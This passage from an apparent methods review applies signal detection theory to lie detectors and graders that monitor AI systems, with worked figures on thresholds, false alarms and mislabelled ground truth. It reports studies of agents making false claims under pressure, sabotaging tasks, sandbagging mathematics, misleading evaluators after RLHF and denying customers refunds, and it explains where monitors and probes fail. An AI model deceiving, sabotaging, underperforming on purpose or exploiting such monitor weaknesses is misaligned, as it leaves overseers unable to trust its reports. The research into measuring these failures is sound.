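| 0.98 | 2.90 | 72% | 90% |

Real detectors can do much worse than this. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and pressured them with faulty tools or conflicting orders. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had done. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a probe could pick out the runs by Google's Gemini models that contained explicit false claims.

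The probe's AUC was 0.979. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught seven of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 21 at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%.

The high AUC and the low hit rate are compatible because AUC averages the hit rate over all false-alarm rates, and rates below 2% make up only a fiftieth of that range. A detector with a hit rate of 0% at those rates and 100% at all higher ones would still have an AUC of 0.98.

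Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than that rate. At the strictest setting it cannot be much higher. Any honest run above that threshold scored higher than the 81% of deceptive runs that the probe missed, and an AUC of 0.979 means that at most 2.6% of honest runs could have done so. The hit rates are imprecise because there were only 37 deceptive runs.

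Comparing detectors at the same low false-alarm rate separates sensitivity from response bias. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes monitored agents that had begun to sabotage their tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a language model did by reading the agent's text. The largest gap for any agent was between 25 and 28 percentage points. Because the false-alarm rates were equal, a looser threshold cannot explain the probes' extra hits.

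Other studies don't commit to an operating point. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports AUC and the hit rate at a default threshold of 0.5, and leaves strict false-alarm limits to future work. These measures are reasonable for comparing how well different internal representations separate lies from truths, which is the paper's purpose, but they don't show how the detectors would perform in use.

Some measures are hard to interpret even when the detector's threshold is fixed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a study that uses lie detectors during a model's training, reports the share of all outputs that are deceptive and escape detection. This share is 1% for a model that lies in 10% of its outputs and escapes detection in a tenth of those cases, but also for a model that lies in 1% of its outputs and is never caught. The study also reports the detector's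 AUC and false-alarm rate, which help show whether a low share comes from a more honest model or a better detector.

### Thresholds that fail on new data

To set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, a researcher collects outputs she knows are honest and finds the score that only 1% of them exceed. The false-alarm rate will stay near 1% only if honest outputs score similarly in use. Even a detector that ranks new lies above new truths can raise too many false alarms if scores for both rise, or miss more lies if they fall.

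In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on models trained to lie. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex or deliberate underperformance in mathematics. They kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it believed the opposite of its answer.

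Three of the detectors had thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary answers to instructions. The Apollo probe follows a method Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The third detector classifies the model from the probabilities of its answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, without using activations. The table gives medians.

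| Detector | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained liars | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On the trained liars, the two probes have the same AUC but very different balanced accuracy. Under equal variance, an AUC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of 68% at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe comes close to that, while the Apollo probe is barely better than guessing.

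The Apollo probe's threshold may not have drifted. With an AUC of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector would catch only 9% of lies and have a balanced accuracy of 54%. By the same calculation, the Did-You-Lie probe would need a false-alarm rate of at least 13%, far above the intended 1%, to reach a balanced accuracy of 65%. Unequal variance could also explain the 65%. If a few lies produce very high scores, the probe could catch them without raising many false alarms. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would distinguish these explanations, but balanced accuracy combines them.

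A language model that read the liars' reasoning had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.82. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

A mistake in setting the threshold can make a detector look much better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a hit rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate for a probe. Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the hit rate fell to 73.2%. The probe's scores did not change, so neither did its AUC. Under equal variance, a probe that catches 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 12% to catch 96%.

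Jailbreak detectors, which flag prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, have the same weakness. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that thresholds set to produce a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated set of prompts produced a higher rate on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 cases.

A new threshold cannot help when a detector's discrimination fails to carry over to new types of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recognise their own lies. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types. Assuming equal variance and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detectors would catch half of the lies of the trained types but fewer than one in ten of the new types. Hopkins and colleagues chose AUC over accuracy so that a badly placed threshold would not distort the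 comparison. Their result therefore points to a loss of discrimination. They suggest this happened because the detectors had learned the surface features of each type of lie.

### Comparing two models with one grader

Researchers often use a grader to find out which of several AI systems is more honest. If a share p of a system's outputs is dishonest, the share that the grader flags will on average be

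measured rate = pH + (1 − p)F = F + (H − F)p

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) use the same relation for graders that mark answers right or wrong. False alarms raise the measured rate and misses lower it, and the two effects cancel only when p equals F/(F + 1 − H). For a grader that misses 5% of dishonest outputs and flags 5% of honest ones, they cancel when half of all outputs are dishonest, and the measured rate is too high when fewer are.

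Suppose two models are each dishonest in 5% of their outputs, and a grader has a d′ of 3.29 for both. The grader flags 5% of the honest outputs from the first model, which writes plainly, and 15% of those from the second, which has a more emphatic style.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of dishonesty | 5% | 5% |
| Grader's d′ | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Grader's c | 0 | −0.61 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
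| Hit rate | 95% | 98.8% |
| Measured rate of dishonesty | 9.5% | 19% |
| Flagged outputs that are dishonest | 50% | 26% |

The second model appears twice as dishonest as the first, although the two are equally honest and the grader is equally good at telling their lies from their honest answers. The second model is like a person with a shifty demeanour, whom judges doubt whether or not he is lying. Grading more outputs would make the false difference look more certain.

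Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee and colleagues recommend:

true rate = (measured rate − F) / (H − F)

With the right values of H and F, the correction returns 5% for both models. But a researcher who measured the grader's errors only on the first model and applied them to both would get 5% for the first and about 16% for the second, so the correction would turn a twofold difference into a threefold one. The grader's error rates must therefore be measured on each model whose honesty is being assessed.

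*ProfBench* (2025) penalizes graders that favor some models over others. It measures how much a grader over- or under-credits each of three models' answers compared with human verdicts, then subtracts the gap between the largest and smallest bias from the grader's score. *OSCAR* (2026) covers graders that choose between two answers and includes a separate effect for answers from the grader's own model family. It also allows for a preference for answers in a particular position, because this bias can make a grader seem less discriminating than it is.

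If a grader's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) are the same for every model, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by H − F. Balanced accuracy is ½ + (H − F)/2, so the grader with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks differences the least. This may explain a result in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Choosing the grader with the highest balanced accuracy identified the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. A grader with high balanced accuracy can still rank models wrongly if it is harsher on one than on another.

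These rates matter when comparing agents. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a single language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged all nine agents. It found deception in 24.8% of decided runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.0% by GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.7% by GPT-6 Astra and none by Claude Opus 5. The main text gives no false-alarm rate for this grader, but the grader flagged none of 472 runs by Opus 5, so its false-alarm rate on that model's honest runs is probably below about 0.6%. The rate may be higher for models that describe their work differently, and the Opus 5 result does not show how many of that model's deceptive runs the grader would have missed.

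The grader reached no verdict on 72 of Astra's 477 runs, for reasons that include judging errors and missing results. If all 72 had been deceptive, Astra's rate would be 16.6%. That is unlikely, but Astra's ranking relative to the models with rates near 15% depends partly on how many of those runs were deceptive.

False alarms matter most when the measured rate is low. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that automated judges found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection. A false-alarm rate of 1% would account for more than half of those detections.

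Measuring such a rate precisely takes many verified examples. In the two-model case, about 70 honest outputs from each model would be enough for the gap between false-alarm rates of 5% and 15% to reach twice its standard error. To estimate each model's true rate of dishonesty while keeping the error from the false-alarm rate alone to about one percentage point, a researcher would need roughly 530 outputs known to be honest from the first model and 1,600 from the second.

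## Human graders and the labels used as ground truth

To measure a grader's error rates, a researcher needs outputs that she already knows to be honest or dishonest. In most lie-detection experiments she knows this because she told the senders when to lie. Nobody gives an AI system such instructions in ordinary use, so the label usually comes from a person or another language model that has read and judged the output. This labeller makes mistakes and has its own threshold for calling an output dishonest. A grader's measured d′ and c therefore depend partly on the labeller.

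### What makes a false statement a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so labeling a statement dishonest requires evidence of what the system took to be true. Without that evidence, the label may mark an honest mistake, such as a wrong date.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* illustrates the difficulty of telling deception from error. In its test, a language model is given a set of facts, including an awkward one, and a user then asks a question to which that fact is relevant. GPT-4o judges the answer, with instructions to count it as deceptive if it tries to make the reader believe something the facts do not support. By this measure, before any further training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. But small models also invent more details by mistake, and GPT-4o is given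 only the answer and the facts, so some of the difference between small and large models may be a difference in competence.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a benchmark called KnownLieBench, in which language models act as customer-service agents for companies that would profit from denying customers what they are owed, such as a refund to their card. A law or published company policy determines what the customer is owed. To check the model's knowledge, the researchers ask it a neutral question about the case before each dialogue, with no customer present and no incentive to deny anything. They score the dialogue for deception only if the model answered correctly. To count a lie, the judge, GPT-5.1, must quote the agent's false claim.

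Models passed the check in 89% to 100% of the cases in which the company owed the customer something. When models had no incentive to deny the claim, the judge found lies in at most 2.1% of any model's dialogues. When they had an incentive but no instruction to lie, it found lies in about 24% of dialogues on average across 18 models, so ignorance is a poor explanation for most of these false claims.

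The check verifies only that the model knows what the customer is owed. A correct answer beforehand does not prove that the model was using the same information when it spoke to the customer. An agent might also invent a fee or a deadline, and the check does not establish whether it believed they were real. In about a third of the dialogues with uninstructed lies, the agent disclosed the owed remedy at some point. Leaving those dialogues out lowers the average deception rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models in this comparison.

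### People who judge AI output

Many developers train language models on human feedback, rewarding answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had picked the correct answer, out of two, to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

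Training hardly changed how often the model was right, but people accepted its wrong outputs much more often. The share accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the programming task.

If a wrong output is the signal, rejecting it is a hit. The main results do not state how often people rejected correct outputs, which would be the false-alarm rate, but other published figures allow a rough estimate. Let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, M the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and F the share of correct outputs that they reject. If training leaves w unchanged, then

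change in approval rate = w × (change in M) − (1 − w) × (change in F)

change in error rate = w × (change in M) + (1 − w) × (change in F)

Adding the two equations removes F and gives w. The overall error rates before and after training then give F.

| Task | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (estimated) | d′ (estimated) | c (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 59% → 35% | 44% → 53% | 0.4 → −0.5 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
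| Reading, general reward | 53% → 30% | 38% → 36% | 0.4 → −0.2 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Programming | 70% → 52% | 37% → 38% | 0.9 → 0.4 | −0.1 → 0.1 |

The results point mainly to weaker discrimination, because people's false-alarm rate barely fell in one task and rose in another. If people had only become readier to accept outputs, that rate would have fallen along with their hit rate. The estimates are imprecise, partly because Wen and colleagues calculated M only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They also counted "unsure" answers as rejections.

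People may have found the outputs harder to judge after training because the model defended wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. Some of its wrong programs also passed every test the evaluators wrote. People spent about as much time on these outputs as on those from before training, so carelessness is an unlikely cause.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that serious bugs made the training unrealistic and may explain much of the result. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. Their criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary training makes models more misleading, but people in the original study still accepted more of the wrong outputs they saw. Those people were judging correctness, and Wen and colleagues did not establish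 what the model believed, so the experiment does not measure how well people detect lies by AI systems.

The studies of AI deception discussed here use people's judgments as the standard for testing an automated judge, but none reports hit and false-alarm rates for the people themselves. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which builds on their work, GPT-4o agreed with one person on 86% of 50 answers, with a 95% interval from 76% to 94%.

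The second comparison also gives Cohen's κ (kappa), which adjusts agreement for the amount expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ was 0.72, which researchers usually describe as substantial agreement. But κ does not show whether a judge leans toward labeling answers deceptive or honest. If a person labels exactly half of the answers deceptive, three judges that lean in different ways could each have 86% agreement with that person and a κ of 0.72.

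| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 14% | 2.16 | 0 |
| 74% | 2% | 2.70 | 0.71 |
| 98% | 26% | 2.70 | −0.71 |

If 5% of a model's answers were deceptive, the second judge would flag about 6% of all answers and the third about 30%.

### A lower threshold or a wider definition

A new prompt can make a judge find more deception by lowering its threshold or by changing what it counts as deceptive. Cundy and Gleave asked GPT-4o to classify answers as deceptive or truthful. A later prompt added a third category, "ambiguous", and an explicit statement that omitting important details can be deceptive. On the same 200 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, the measured deception rate was 23.5% with the first prompt and 30.0% with the later one. The researchers attribute the increase to partial disclosures and deflections that the judge may have classified as truthful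 under the two-category prompt.

One disputed answer came from a version of the model trained further. A museum curator asks an AI assistant whether the collection is ready for a gala. The assistant knows that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit, but says that preparations are going smoothly and mentions a new desk. The two-way prompt labelled this truthful, while the three-way prompt and a human annotator labelled it deceptive. In another case, the assistant warns of an "extremely high risk" on a delivery route without giving the exact figure of 35%. The three-way prompt labelled this deceptive too, but the annotator considered it truthful.

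The overall rate of flagged answers does not show whether a judge's threshold is lower or its definition is wider. Suppose a judge using its original prompt flags 22.5% of a model's 1,000 answers. Either change could raise this rate to 30%.

| Kind of answer | Number | Flagged by original prompt | Flagged with lower threshold | Flagged with wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a false statement | 200 | 90% | 96% | 90% |
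| Leaves out a damaging fact | 100 | 10% | 21% | 85% |
| Honest | 700 | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 22.5% | 30% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold mostly adds honest answers to the flagged group, because there are so many of them. Widening the definition adds omissions.

The wider definition lowers the judge's d′ from 2.87 to 2.32 if the labels count omissions as honest, but raises it from 1.99 to 2.84 if they count omissions as dishonest. A researcher must therefore decide how to label omissions before she can say which prompt discriminates better.

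The published comparison of the real prompts gives only part of the necessary evidence. If the three-way prompt had only lowered the threshold, the judge would have flagged every answer it flagged with the two-way prompt, plus some others. Instead, it flagged 18 new answers from Llama-3.1-8B but dropped five of the original 47. This suggests that the prompt changed more than the threshold, although some reversals could be chance, because each verdict with the two-way prompt came from a single random sample of the judge's output.

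The annotator also labelled the answers on which the prompts disagreed, without knowing which prompt had given which label. The researchers repeated this for two later versions of the model, one fine-tuned on answers preferred by a simulated labelling process and one then trained further with reinforcement learning. Part of the labelling process rewarded lies that a lie detector missed. The figures in the last column below assume that the prompts were right whenever they agreed, and use the annotator's labels where they disagreed.

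| Version of the model | Two-way prompt | Three-way prompt | Disagreements | Deceptive, says annotator | Resulting deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.5% | 30.0% | 27 | 9 | 25.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.0% | 47.0% | 21 | 13 | about 45% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74.0% | 33 | 28 | 71.5% |

The three-way prompt matched the annotator's labels more often for all three versions. For the original model, however, the two-way prompt's rate is closer to the rate in the last column. The annotator called only nine disputed answers deceptive, so at least half of the 18 new flags were false alarms by the annotator's labels. After reinforcement learning, 28 of the 33 new flags were correct, which fits the researchers' observation that the trained model often misled by omission.

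These data are still not enough to calculate either prompt's hit rate or false-alarm rate, because nobody checked the answers on which the prompts agreed. To tell whether the prompts differ in threshold or in how they define deception, people would have to use written definitions to sort a sample of all the answers into false statements, omissions and honest disclosures. Researchers could then compare how often each prompt flags each kind.

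A second test would use the probability a judge gives each label, which the three-way judge already produces. If the two-way judge did the same, a researcher could lower its cutoff until it flagged 30% of the answers. If these were the same answers the three-way judge flagged, a lower cutoff would be enough to explain the change. If not, the judges would be using different evidence.

### Changing the judge

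Changing the judge can change the measured deception rate even if the instructions stay the same. KnownLieBench tested this with five language models. Two people independently labelled 60 dialogues and resolved their disagreements, and each model then graded every dialogue three times. To qualify, a judge needed a κ of at least 0.70 and a false-positive rate of at most 15% on each half of the set.

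The quoted term here means the share of the judge's "lie" verdicts that the people rejected, not the false-alarm rate. We can still calculate hit and false-alarm rates from the published figures for agreement, κ and rejected verdicts, because those figures fit a set in which 42 of the 60 dialogues contained a lie. The table gives these rates, along with d′ and c calculated using the log-linear correction. The last column shows how far each judge's deception rates differed from GPT-5.1's when the judge regraded dialogues by three other models.

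| Judge | Qualified? | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 100% | 24% | 3.3 | −1.0 | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 95% | 6% | 3.2 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 90% | 6% | 2.8 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | No | 85% | 0% | 3.4 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 96% | 28% | 2.3 | −0.6 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.1, the benchmark's official judge, missed no lies but was strongly biased towards answering "lie". People rejected only 9.3% of its "lie" verdicts, so it met the requirement easily. That share was low because most of the dialogues contained lies. If only 5% of dialogues had contained lies, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have made about 82% of its "lie" verdicts wrong.

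The 24% figure is imprecise because only 18 of the dialogues had no lie. It also cannot apply to every model, because GPT-5.1 flagged no lies in the scored dialogues by GPT-5.5. Honest dialogues in the validation set may have been harder to judge than those in the scored set. The two people may also have been reluctant to call borderline claims lies, in which case the judge appears suspicious partly because their threshold was high.

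Claude Haiku 4.5 met the agreement requirement, but its deception rates differed more from GPT-5.1's than those of any judge that failed. Part of the difference arose because the software counted Haiku's badly formatted answers as "no lie". Without those answers, its average difference was 5.4 points, still more than for two of the judges that failed. Each judge's largest difference for a single combination of model, incentive and customer trust was between 10 and 20 points.

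The main comparisons varied less from judge to judge. Every judge found that models lied more when instructed to than when they only had an incentive, and that their lies succeeded more often with trusting customers. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* therefore provides firmer evidence for these differences than for any model's exact deception rate.

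### What wrong labels do to d′ and c

Even a small share of wrong labels can make a good grader look poor. A grader with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. Suppose the labeller calls 10% of dishonest outputs honest and 10% of honest outputs dishonest, and that, for now, its mistakes are unrelated to the grader's.

If half of 1,000 outputs are dishonest, the labeller marks 450 of them correctly and adds 50 honest ones by mistake. The grader flags 90% of the first group and 10% of the second:

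measured hit rate = (450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 500 = 82%

By the same reasoning, the measured false-alarm rate is 18%. The measured d′ falls to 1.83, but c stays at 0 because the errors are symmetrical.

If only 50 of the 1,000 outputs are dishonest, the labeller marks 45 of them correctly. But it also marks 95 of the 950 honest outputs as dishonest, so most of its "dishonest" labels are wrong:

measured hit rate = (45 × 0.9 + 95 × 0.1) / 140 = 35.7%

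The grader correctly passes most of the 95 honest outputs mislabelled as deceptive, and the researcher records each pass as a miss. The measured false-alarm rate hardly changes, at 10.5%, because nearly all the outputs labelled honest really are honest. These rates give a d′ of 0.89 and a c of 0.81.

| Share of outputs that are dishonest | "Dishonest" labels that are correct | Measured hit rate | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured d′ | Measured c |
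|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 18% | 1.83 | 0 |
| 20% | 69% | 65% | 12% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 32% | 36% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 8% | 17% | 10% | 0.31 | 1.12 |

The grader is the same in every row, but in the lower rows it seems both weak and truth-biased. A developer who believed these figures might lower the grader's threshold and produce many more false alarms. Even a perfect grader would have a measured hit rate of only 32% if 5% of outputs were dishonest.

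A labeller's bias can make a grader appear biased in the opposite direction. Suppose that half the outputs are dishonest, and that a labeller never labels an honest output dishonest but misses 30% of the dishonest ones. The same grader then has a measured false-alarm rate of 28% and a c of −0.36. It appears too suspicious because the lies it catches and the labeller missed are counted as false alarms.

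Wrong labels can also make a grader look too good. An evasive answer that fools the labeller may also fool the grader, especially if both are similar language models. In the example with equal numbers of honest and dishonest outputs, suppose half of the grader's mistakes are on outputs that the labeller also got wrong. The measured d′ is then 2.56, which is correct only because two errors cancel. If more of the mistakes coincide, the measured value is too high, and if all of them do, the grader seems perfect.

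### Ways to get better labels

Researchers know the right label when they construct the case themselves, by writing a false answer, instructing a model to deceive, or planting an error, as in the overseer experiment with restaurants. But a grader that catches constructed lies may miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* found a large gap of this kind. The researchers paired deceptive answers from two Llama models with truthful answers to the same questions. When the model had been instructed to deceive, their probes scored the deceptive answer higher in 90% to 100% of pairs. Without that instruction, they did so in 53% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model and the probe's training data. At the usual threshold, the probes flagged only 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

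Some of this gap may come from the labels. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the judge, labelled these answers. The uninstructed lies were mostly subtle omissions and euphemisms, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answers did. If some of those answers were honest, the probes were right not to flag them.

Checking what a model knows avoids treating ignorance as deceit, but it works best when the truth can be looked up in a document. KnownLieBench can rely on refund policies and laws. For an agent that claims to have tested its code, researchers would need a record of what the agent did. Checks are harder to design for vague promises, forecasts and opinions. Even when it is clear what the model knows, someone still has to decide whether its answer was misleading.

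Taking a majority vote among several labellers can reduce labelling errors. If three people each mislabel 10% of outputs independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. When 5% of outputs are dishonest, using three labellers instead of one raises the grader's measured d′ from 0.89 to 1.57, still well below the true value of 2.56. Five labellers would raise it to about 2.1.

Combining labellers' votes helps less when they make the same mistakes. A polished evasion may fool all of them, and a vote cannot settle whether an omission counts as deception. The experiments on human lies showed that people also differ in how readily they accuse anyone, so a panel's average threshold depends on who is on it. Labellers should work without seeing an automated verdict. When Loconte and colleagues gave people an AI system's verdicts on human accounts, the people's accuracy depended heavily on the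 system's. Labels influenced in this way would share the system's mistakes.

Another option is to correct the measured rates by checking some of the labels more carefully. Let q be the share of "dishonest" labels that are right and r the share of "honest" labels that are wrong. If the grader's and labeller's mistakes are independent, then

true H − F = (measured H − measured F) / (q − r)

When 5% of outputs are dishonest, the measured difference is 0.25, q is 0.32 and r is 0.006. Dividing 0.25 by q − r, or 0.314, gives the correct difference of 0.80. But if q were estimated from a careful check of only 100 "dishonest" labels, its standard error would be nearly five percentage points. An estimate one standard error too high would give a corrected difference of about 0.70, and one too low by the same amount would give about 0.94.
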